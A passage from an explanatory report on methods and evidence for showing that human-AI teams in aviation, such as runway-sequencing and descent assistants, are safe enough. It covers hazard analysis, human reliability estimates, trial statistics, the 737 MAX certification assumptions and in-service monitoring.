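These answers are judgements about what each method prompts people to consider, and a good HAZOP group might find all six hazards. With the guide word "no", the group would ask what happens if the controller doesn't object, and would probably write that an unwanted order takes effect. But they could easily miss that both aircraft slow down, because the radio call to B is a separate exchange between the controller and a pilot.

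HAZOP has the advantage of covering operability as well as hazards. Pointless changes may never cause an accident, but they could lead controllers to switch the assistant off.

### Unsafe combinations

Even with STPA, the analyst has to think of B while examining an instruction to A. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore propose going through combinations of actions systematically. If the controller and the assistant can each slow A, B, both or neither, there are 16 combinations (4 × 4). Ten leave no gap, because either neither aircraft slows (one combination) or both do (nine).

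In seven of those nine, either the controller or the assistant slows both aircraft, and an analyst could find that error by studying that party alone. In the other two, the controller slows one aircraft and the assistant slows the other. Either action alone would have been right, much as either plan would probably have worked at Überlingen.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Three team members with five possible actions each would have 32,768 (2¹⁵) combinations, before considering the order in which they act. Kopeikin and colleagues developed an algorithm to manage this growth and automate part of the search. They also examine timing, such as one member starting a task before another has stopped, which is a common problem in handovers. In the 2024 thesis *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, Kopeikin applied the full method to a team of crewed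 and uncrewed aircraft and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

An older extension, STPA-Coordination, focuses on how decision-makers coordinate. In *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, Johnson (2017) added four ways coordination can be flawed and nine elements to examine, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Johnson used it to study uncrewed aircraft flying alongside other traffic and found hazardous situations that were not in the official analysis.

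The method produces a lot of material. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design* (Pennington, 2024) applied it to AI "wingmen" that would fly with human fighter pilots and identified 290 loss scenarios and causal factors, which led to 83 design considerations. The modelling took 54 hours, according to *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024). For an autonomous satellite system, *Safety-driven Concept Development using System Theoretic Process Analysis Extended for Coordination* (Matarazzo, 2025) derived 139 design constraints from a single coordination relationship.

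A long list of predicted failures isn't necessarily correct or complete. Johnson supervised both Pennington's and Matarazzo's work, and the people who developed the extensions also made the two comparisons with earlier analyses. A second analysis will often find something new whatever the method, so a fairer test would give two independent groups the same design and later check their predictions against what went wrong in trials.

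The study closest to such a check is Norwegian. *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA-Coordination to a five-day military course in which operators controlled up to three drones. Operators sometimes mistook a colleague's suggestion for an order, or an order for a suggestion, particularly when they swapped roles. Frequent alerts caused them to miss cues or respond late. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and how long it would continue a task.

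Stensrud and colleagues turned these observations into proposals for the interface and training. Because they had seen the problems on the course before analysing them, the study shows that the method can organise real failures, but not that it would have predicted them.

### How does the AI fail?

HAZOP and STPA let analysts ask what happens if the AI is wrong, but neither lists the ways a learned model is likely to be wrong. A safety questionnaire that Stroeve and colleagues applied to ISA showed that the developers needed to know more about how AI can fail and whether people can detect its failures. To fill these gaps, analysts would need one model of the AI's failures and another of how the human and the AI fail together.

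Larwood and colleagues have made a start on the first. Their method has five steps:

1. Draw the activities of the human and the machine in parallel lanes.
2. Mark every point where information passes between them.
3. Apply a general list of failures to each point.
4. Adapt those failures to the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

They model the human and the machine as two linked cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, which may run at very different speeds. For information that passes from the AI to the user, they suggest two sets of questions, which they call lenses. One concerns the user's intent, and whether people will use the output as the designers expected. The other concerns the machine's behaviour:

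| Property | Question about the AI |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable? |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a pattern? |
| Variability | Does the same input always give the same output? |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? |
| Uncertainty | How does the AI handle doubtful inputs and report its confidence? |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design? |

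Larwood and colleagues use an invented assistant for air traffic controllers as their example, which they present as a command and control system. They based it on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to give an aircraft with a fuel emergency an earlier landing. The controller and the assistant each work out where to put an unplanned arrival in the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans.

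Larwood and colleagues take one possible failure, a recommendation that the controller can't understand in time, and trace it forward to its effects and back to its causes. They find that the controller may start ignoring the assistant, or do the opposite and follow its advice without understanding it. The cause may be that the data lie at the edge of what the AI can handle, or that small changes in the data keep reordering the sequence.

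The question about stability would be particularly useful in the example with aircraft A and B. If the two orders are almost equally efficient, a one-second change in a predicted landing time could reverse the proposal and restart the countdown. A HAZOP group might find this with the guide word "more", but a designer who knows that learned models can behave this way would look for it from the start.

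The published example covers only a few interactions, and Larwood and colleagues don't compare their results with those of another method. They intend the lists as a starting point for analysts to extend, and want them to keep using established methods for the interface and the equipment.

### Putting numbers on human error

A safety assessment may also need to know how likely each failure is. Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error, mostly with methods from nuclear power. The best-known early method, THERP, dates from 1983. Many later ones start with a base probability for a type of task and multiply it by factors for the conditions:

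P = P₀ × F₁ × F₂ × …

In SPAR-H, a method developed for the US nuclear regulator, the base probability of misjudging a situation is 0.01. Barely adequate time multiplies it by 10, and high stress by 2. If both apply to a controller who has 15 seconds to recognise a bad landing order, the probability of misjudgement would be 0.2.

Simple multiplication can give impossible answers. A poor display would multiply the result by another 10, making the probability 2. When there are three or more unfavourable conditions, SPAR-H therefore uses a different formula, in which F is the product of all the factors:

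P = P₀F ÷ (P₀(F − 1) + 1)

With F = 200, the probability is 2 ÷ 2.99, or about 0.67.

Aviation has borrowed these methods. Jafarli and Al-Douri's *Identifying Human Failure Events (HFEs) in the Context of Aviation Incidents* describes CARA, a 2007 version for air traffic controllers, and an adaptation of SPAR-H for pilots. The paper applies a newer method, Phoenix, to the crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the second of the two Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Phoenix separates errors of information, decision and action, and links each to causes such as poor training or distraction.

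The base probability of an incorrect action when holding the control column was 0.00029. High stress and reduced attention nearly tripled it, to 0.0008. The highest probability was for trimming the aircraft by hand, which the crew had been unable to do. This result is plausible, but Jafarli and Al-Douri already knew how the flight had ended, and they took the base probabilities and multipliers from earlier work. The 737 MAX software was also conventional automation. Jafarli and Al-Douri leave AI to future research, which they say should first define how AI systems fail and then estimate how often.

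### Why there are no good factors for AI

A factor for reliance on AI derived from one experiment can't be assumed to apply to another task. In the automation-bias study, students missed 3% of events without an aid and 41% with an aid that failed to announce them, a factor of about 14. In the eye-tracking study of breast screening, readers typically missed 29% of certain cancers without AI and 61% when the AI had missed them too, a factor of about 2. Multiplying the screening readers' 29% by the students' factor would give an impossible miss rate of about 400%.

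Trust is difficult to represent with a single number. Time pressure nearly always makes people less accurate, but greater trust makes users more likely to accept wrong advice and less likely to reject correct advice. A multiplier on the error rate would have to be above 1 for the first error and below 1 for the second. Trust also changes with experience, so a figure from a user's first week might be wrong six months later.

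An AI's opacity could make team failures more or less likely. A user who can't follow the AI's reasoning may miss its errors, or may distrust it and check more carefully. In several experiments, explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong advice.

Model updates are harder still because they have no standard size. An update might change nothing that users notice, or it might reverse a rule they have relied on for years. It can also make measurements of the other factors out of date, since researchers would have taken them with the old model.

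The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a database, SACADA, for recording how control room crews perform in simulator training. A similar record for AI would have to include the AI's version, what it advised, whether the advice was right and what the user did.

Better error categories would also help. Jafarli and Al-Douri adopt a recent proposal to separate "no action taken" from an action at the wrong time. In the landing example, an objection after 16 seconds has the same effect as no objection, but the remedies differ. Frequent late objections suggest that the countdown is too short, while missing objections suggest that controllers aren't seeing the proposals.

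### How the human and the AI fail together

Multiplying the AI's error rate by the user's gives the probability that both fail only if their errors are independent. THERP may offer an alternative, because it accounts for operators who influence one another. It has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability that a second person fails after the first has failed. In the table, *p* is the second person's usual probability of failure, set here at 0.01. The last column treats the user as the second person and assumes that the AI is wrong once in 1,000 decisions.

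| Dependence | Formula | Probability that the user misses the AI's error | Missed errors per million decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | *p* | 0.01 | 10 |
| Low | (1 + 19*p*) ÷ 20 | 0.06 | 60 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*p*) ÷ 7 | 0.15 | 151 |
| High | (1 + *p*) ÷ 2 | 0.505 | 505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |

The result varies a hundredfold even though the individual reliability of the AI and the user does not change. An applicant could therefore make a weak safety case look strong by choosing a low level of dependence.

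THERP's dependence levels describe people, and it isn't clear which one suits a user checking an AI. The students who followed 65% of their aid's wrong instructions were between "high" and "complete". A radiologist who forms an opinion before seeing the AI's marks should be less dependent, but how much less needs to be measured. Until someone measures it, the formulas are more useful for showing how much the result depends on the assumed level than for calculating the result.

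### The framework of Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij

In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues published a framework for combining such methods during design. Its assessment cycle has seven steps. The assessors set their aims and criteria, describe the whole operation, list the conditions that can vary, and build critical scenarios from them. They then assess the scenarios, combine the results, and improve any assessment that is too uncertain to support a decision.

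The framework covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, societal sustainability and environmental sustainability. Assessors rate each as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable, and may give more than one rating if the evidence is inconclusive. This rule usefully stops a design from passing merely because nobody has found a problem yet.

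Stroeve and colleagues applied the framework to ISA in seven of these areas. At an early stage of the design, they could not rule out any rating for the five areas they assessed. Later they could rule out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability, but not for responsibility or liability. Nobody had defined the developers' responsibilities, and a controller might be liable after following bad advice. They concluded that ISA was not ready for trials in a working tower.

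Using the same scenarios for every area also exposes trade-offs. Controllers wanted ISA to adapt to their individual styles, which might make it more efficient. Stroeve and colleagues warn that such adaptation could reduce its value for safety, increase liability risk and complicate training.

The framework also gives designers a reason to start with the quicker methods, since a problem such as a confusing countdown takes much less work to find in a meeting than in a simulator. Stroeve and colleagues estimate that preparing, running and analysing the simulator trial took eight people 90 days, while the HAZOP and a review against 95 human factors requirements each took a day.

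Stroeve and colleagues have not yet compared their framework with other approaches, and they leave STPA to future work. The framework excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in service. They produced no error probabilities for ISA, but they propose a computer simulation of the runway, ISA, the controllers and the pilots. They would run it many times with different delays and errors to estimate how often an aircraft would enter the runway when it shouldn't. The simulation would need a realistic figure for how often controllers miss a bad sequence, which the ISA trials have not yet measured.

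## What evidence would show that a human-AI team is safe enough?

An applicant has to build the case for a human-AI team in stages, because each kind of evidence leaves different questions open.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of the design | Which failures could cause harm, and what the design assumes about people | Whether those assumptions are true |
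| Prototype trials | Whether users understand the displays and the division of tasks | How often trained users will miss errors |
| Full simulations with licensed users | How well teams cope with planted errors and high workload | Behaviour after months of use, or in situations nobody thought to simulate |
| Limited introduction | How real traffic, weather and rosters affect the team | Performance outside those limits, or the rate of rare failures |
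| Monitoring in service | Trends in errors, reliance and skill | Safety before the first flight |

Aviation has almost no evidence from the last two stages. Stroeve and colleagues measure a design's maturity by its technology readiness level, from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a system proven in operation). In July 2026 they put AI for cockpits and air traffic control rooms at levels 1 to 6, which are all research and development. ISA, the runway sequencing assistant, was at level 5 or 6.

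A limited introduction could begin in "shadow mode", in which the AI processes live traffic but nobody acts on its output. This measures how often the AI is wrong in real conditions, without risk, but not how controllers would respond to it. They might then use the AI in light traffic. Good results there wouldn't necessarily carry over to heavy traffic, when controllers have less time to check its output.

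### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

On the 737 MAX, an assumption about pilots went from analysis into service without a realistic test. The software that pushed the nose down, known as MCAS, was conventional automation, but its safety case depended on what pilots would do if it activated wrongly. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, examined that part of the case after the two crashes. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

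- Pilots would readily recognise an unwanted input and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised in training.

Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. They led Boeing to classify an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two steps below "catastrophic". Under the usual guidance, a major failure is allowed to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic failure must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault may cause it. Boeing's assumptions about pilots therefore helped determine how reliable the equipment had to be.

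Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, so the pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. But it did not simulate the sensor fault that could trigger MCAS. In service, that fault also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produced alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

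Three crews met the real failure, and each responded differently. On the flight before the first crash, the pilots countered several nose-down inputs before they noticed the pattern. They cut off the electric trim, turned it back on, saw the problem return, cut it off again and flew to their destination. The next crew countered more than 20 inputs in about six minutes but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian Airlines crew cut off the electric trim while the aircraft was still badly out of trim. They had apparently turned it back on by about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down again.

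The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots' responses. It based this conclusion on preliminary accident reports and stressed when it announced the findings that it had not analysed the pilots' actions.

Tests of human-AI teams should simulate a failure along with everything else the same fault would cause, such as false readings on the pilot's display and several alarms.

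### How the rules on pilot response changed

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including re-examining the assumptions for the MAX and other airliners, developing ways to validate such assumptions, and setting design standards for systems that show crews which action is most urgent. A joint study by the FAA and industry had already warned in 2002 that no method was available to evaluate the probability of human error with a particular design.

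Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 115 gave the FAA two years to require safety assessments of significant design changes, and these assessments must consider "realistic pilot response times". A stricter provision, in the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements*, requires applicants to support their assumed response times with test data, analysis or other technical validation. It takes effect only after the FAA issues regulations based on an expert review of these assumptions.

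The FAA's main rule since then, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), deals mostly with equipment. It tightens the requirements for failures that stay hidden until another failure occurs. The rule responds to four NTSB recommendations, all older than the MAX accidents. One of them asked for guidance to ensure that applicants identify and justify their assumptions about new technology. The FAA wrote that it was still implementing section 115. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the agency aimed to issue revised guidance on pilot reaction times by the end of 2025.

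FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts* describes wider checks on manufacturers' assumptions about people, including response times. The boards that evaluate new airliners to determine training needs must now include airline pilots with different levels of experience. Research on alerts has moved more slowly. A subcommittee that advises the FAA (2024) called new design standards urgent, but the research project was still waiting for confirmation of its funding.

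Realistic response times would not be enough for a Level 2B system, because a pilot who receives a plausible but wrong decision from an AI may see no reason to respond, whereas the MAX crews knew that something was wrong. An applicant's estimate of the share of AI errors that users will catch is also an assumption about people, and it needs the same validation.

### How many trials without a failure?

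If a team fails at a rate *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, and more if the team fails in any of them.

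| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

A good team can easily fail such a test. A team with a true failure rate of 1 in 2,000, half the maximum allowed, would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent, and they aren't if the same few people do all of them. If eight controllers each completed 375 trials, the results would show much more about those eight than about other controllers. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per person and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same person. With a correlation of only 0.05, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 150 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 1 in 1,000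 to about 1 in 50.

The trials must also be relevant. Three thousand calm descents are almost no evidence of how a team would handle a failed autopilot in a storm. Simulators help because researchers can create an emergency whenever they like. If an emergency occurs once in 100,000 flights, seeing it 3,000 times in service would take 300 million flights, more than the world's airlines make in seven years. Simulating it 3,000 times, at an hour each, would take 250 twelve-hour days, but would cover only that one kind of emergency.

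Few applicants could do this for every hazard, so it often makes more sense to reduce how much safety depends on the user. For example, if an independent limiter stopped an assistant from commanding an unsafe speed, safety would depend less on the pilot catching that error. Engineers can test the limiter millions of times without a pilot.

### Crews who expect a failure

Trials can also make people look more capable than they would be in service. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came in the usual training format, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

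Pilots who expect a failure have less to do when it happens, because they already suspect that something is wrong and have thought of a response. Similarly, Boeing's simulator pilots had an easier task than the MAX crews because they had fewer competing signs to interpret.

The first AI error that a participant encounters is the most informative, because afterward the participant knows that the study includes errors. But counting only first errors makes the sample very small. If 30 pilots each recovered from their first AI error, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%. Researchers can keep later errors more surprising by spreading them over several visits and adding many ordinary flights.

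### A test for one Level 2B function

The test below is for a hypothetical assistant that manages speed during an airliner's descent. It decides when to slow down, operates the throttle and airbrakes, and can take over other tasks or hand them back by agreement with the pilot. The applicant wants to show that one pilot with the assistant performs about as well as a crew of two without it.

Participating pilots should come from several airlines and range from new first officers to experienced captains. Test pilots are useful for finding faults, but they are unusually skilled and used to things going wrong. Industry has no settled way to choose a representative group. *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario Based Human Factors Evaluation*, published by GAMA, an association of aircraft manufacturers, finds that current guidance lacks detailed selection criteria. All participants should complete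 only the training that airlines would give.

As a baseline, two-pilot crews fly the same descents with conventional automation. To make the hazards comparable, researchers secretly alter a speed in the crew's navigation computer where the assistant would choose a wrong speed.

**Planted errors.** Each team flies 40 descents over four visits and meets eight errors, drawn from these types:

- The assistant follows an old speed limit after the controller has changed it by radio.
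- It slows down too late and gives a convincing reason.
- A blocked sensor misleads it, and it raises no alert.
- It returns a task while the pilot is talking to the controller.
- It shuts down at a busy moment, with every alarm that the real failure would cause.

Some flights should also include decisions that are surprising but correct. Otherwise, a pilot who rejected everything unusual would look like an excellent monitor.

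| What to measure | How | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | Share of planted errors that the team corrects before the aircraft passes a safety limit | Statistically, no more than 5 percentage points below the baseline |
| First surprise | Outcome of each team's first planted error | Every team stays within the safety limits |
| Awareness | SAGAT questions, including who has each task | No more than 5 points below the baseline |
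| Reliance | Correct decisions accepted and wrong decisions overridden | A separate minimum for each |
| Workload | Pilots' ratings and how quickly they answer radio calls | No slower than the baseline in the busiest descents |
| Takeover | Time from the assistant's shutdown to stable manual control | 95% of pilots need less than half the time available |

The applicant and the regulator should agree on the criteria before the first flight, and the team should have to meet all of them. A low workload does not make up for poor recovery, and may even mean that the pilot has stopped checking. The takeover criterion is based on the slower pilots' response times because an average would hide the pilots most likely to run out of time.

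The 5-point margin largely determines the size of the trial. If both kinds of team correct 90% of errors, and results from the same team are slightly correlated, the applicant needs about 75 teams of each kind (225 pilots) to have an 80% chance of passing on recovery. A 10-point margin would require only about 19 teams of each kind, but a new team could then pass while failing to correct 20% of errors, twice the baseline's 10%.

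The studies of FOCUS, COMBI and ISA had between five and eight participants each. They could help improve a design, but they were much too small to show that it was as safe as current operations. Even if all 75 new teams in the larger trial recovered from their first error, the 95% upper bound on the rate of failure to recover would still be 4%.

### NASA-supported research on new roles

Other methods can cover some of what a simulator trial leaves out. *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* (Neogi, Graydon and colleagues) reviews three NASA-funded projects on new ways to divide work between humans and machines, mainly for electric aircraft that take off vertically.

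Researchers at Pennsylvania State University built a computer model of a drone delivery service with five vehicles making 60 flights a day. One vehicle had a degraded battery that would eventually leave it without enough energy to finish a flight. They varied who had which information and when they checked it. No arrangement detected the fault perfectly, and more monitoring meant more work for everyone. The researchers pointed out that delayed work has immediate consequences, while a skipped check usually goes unnoticed if nothing is wrong. A pilot trial should therefore record whether pilots make their checks, even on flights without planted errors.

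Another team, led by Collins Aerospace, used mathematical proof. It modelled a pilot and an automated co-pilot together, then checked by computer whether the model could ever break selected safety requirements. Such a proof covers every case in the model, which no number of trials can do, but it doesn't cover cases outside the model. A group at Iowa State University pointed out that if designers leave a dangerous scenario out of any safety model, a successful verification is no evidence that the system can handle that scenario.

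People often handle situations that designers left out. Neogi and colleagues cite an analysis of major incidents in which pilots prevented a possible catastrophe. Equipment had malfunctioned in 55% of these incidents, and in over 45% of those cases no checklist or procedure covered the malfunction. Neogi and colleagues note that researchers know much more about how people fail than about how they succeed in such cases. A comparison based only on known errors could therefore miss much of what a second pilot contributes. The test above should include at least one problem that has no procedure, although the test's designers would still have to think of it.

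Because no assessment will find every hazard, Neogi and colleagues recommend introducing new kinds of teams in stages, starting with work such as fighting wildfires and hurricane relief. The benefits there may justify more risk, and operators can look for warning signs before these teams carry ordinary passengers. This is a sensible way to discover unexpected problems, but it provides weaker evidence about airline flying, where long quiet periods may threaten attention more than urgent work does.

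### EASA's research on reduced crews

EASA commissioned a study, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, of whether airliners could fly safely with fewer pilots at the controls. It covered extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies during the cruise while the other rests, and single-pilot operations, in which only one pilot is on board for the whole flight.

The researchers concluded in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that extended minimum-crew operations were as safe as flying with two pilots. They were concerned about a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated, the loss of cross-checking, the grogginess of a resting pilot woken by an emergency, and toilet breaks that would leave nobody at the controls. EASA has since turned to "smart cockpit" technology that might address some of these problems.

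That conclusion puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as the 5-point margin does in the test of the descent assistant, but it doesn't prove that every reduced crew would be unsafe. The research also exposes a weakness in that test, whose participants would be rested and awake. Anyone seeking approval for a lone pilot would need to add night sessions and scenarios in which the pilot stops responding or a colleague has to take over within minutes of waking.

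### Monitoring in service

Under international rules, airlines and air traffic organisations must have a safety management system, a continuous process for finding hazards and checking that safeguards work. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026), in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)*, propose using it to monitor human-AI teams. They suggest tracking how often users override the AI and how often the two make conflicting decisions, as well as unusual confidence levels reported by the AI, as early warnings. The proposal is conceptual and includes no trial data or costs.

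Override rates are cheap to collect but hard to interpret. Consider a tower where an AI makes about 110,000 suggestions a year and 1 in 1,000 is wrong. In the first year, the controllers override 70% of the wrong ones. Later, the number of overrides falls by more than half. Leaving aside overrides of correct suggestions, there are two quite different explanations:

| | Wrong suggestions | Overridden | Accepted |
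|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Later, if controllers check less | 110 | 33 | 77 |
| Later, if the AI improves | 47 | 33 | 14 |

To find out which it is, someone has to examine suggestions that the controllers accepted. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take more than 3,600 hours a year, the work of about two full-time staff for one tower. Reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take only about 33 hours, but if controllers were accepting 77 errors a year, the sample would contain none of them about half the time.

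Software could compare each accepted suggestion with what happened next and pass only the doubtful ones to a reviewer. If that software also used AI, it might need to be qualified itself. In its September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific authorities, EASA argues that an AI tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies all its output, but does need it if an organisation relies on unverified output for safety. Nobody would check the suggestions this software didn't pass on, so it would need qualification.

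Refresher training is a cheaper way to measure whether people still catch errors. Airline pilots already return to the simulator, typically every six months. If 500 pilots each met one planted AI error per visit, the airline would collect 1,000 observations a year, enough to estimate the catch rate to within about 3 percentage points. At 15 minutes each, these tests would take 250 simulator hours. Pilots would probably be more alert than on an ordinary flight, so changes in the catch rate over time would be more informative than the rate itself. The same visits could include tasks without the AI, such as planning a diversion, to check for the loss of skill that some studies of doctors suggest.

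A model that stays the same can also become less accurate as conditions change, which is called drift. For example, if an airline introduced aircraft that approach faster than those in ISA's training data, ISA's landing predictions might become less accurate. A computer can easily compare every predicted landing time with the actual one. The approval should state how large the error may become before the operator restricts or suspends the function.

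Incident reports can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure, but only if they describe the AI's role. Ziakkas and colleagues warn that staff may not report odd AI behaviour because they see it as a technical matter. If a reporting form has no categories for AI, adding fields for the model version and whether the human or the AI had the task would take little effort. An investigator could then see, for instance, that most reports of missed handovers came after a particular update.

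### Approval after a change

Updates can undermine earlier evidence even when the applicant reassesses the system, as happened with MCAS. In March 2016, during the aircraft's development, Boeing decided to extend the software to lower speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a simulator, and Boeing kept the same classifications. But the tests still left out the alerts that a faulty sensor would cause, which was their central weakness.

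Section 115 of the US law addresses part of this problem by calling for applicants to update their safety assessments after each further significant change and to give the FAA the underlying data and assumptions. With AI, however, a change that looks minor to engineers may matter a great deal to users.

One way to assess an update is to run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic. If their outputs differed in 2,000 of a million situations, experts could review all the differences in about 33 hours, at a minute each. But recordings can't show how users would respond to the new outputs, so the amount of further testing should depend on what has changed for them:

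| Effect of the update | Reasonable evidence before release |
|---|---|
| No differences in recorded traffic | Normal software checks and closer monitoring |
| Different outputs, but the same tasks and explanations | Expert review, a briefing for users and a small simulator trial |
| Different decisions, explanations or handovers | A new trial with planted errors and a baseline |

Repeating the full trial for every model update would be expensive. ISA's simulator trial occupied eight people for 90 days, so a supplier that updated its model every quarter would need a team of that size all year. Suppliers therefore have a reason to group updates, though this delays improvements.

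An urgent fix leaves the operator with fewer options. If a supplier discovers that an assistant sometimes misses a runway change, keeping the old version in service is dangerous, but an untested replacement could introduce a different error. The operator could switch the function off until testing is complete, provided it has enough staff who have stayed in practice at doing the work themselves.
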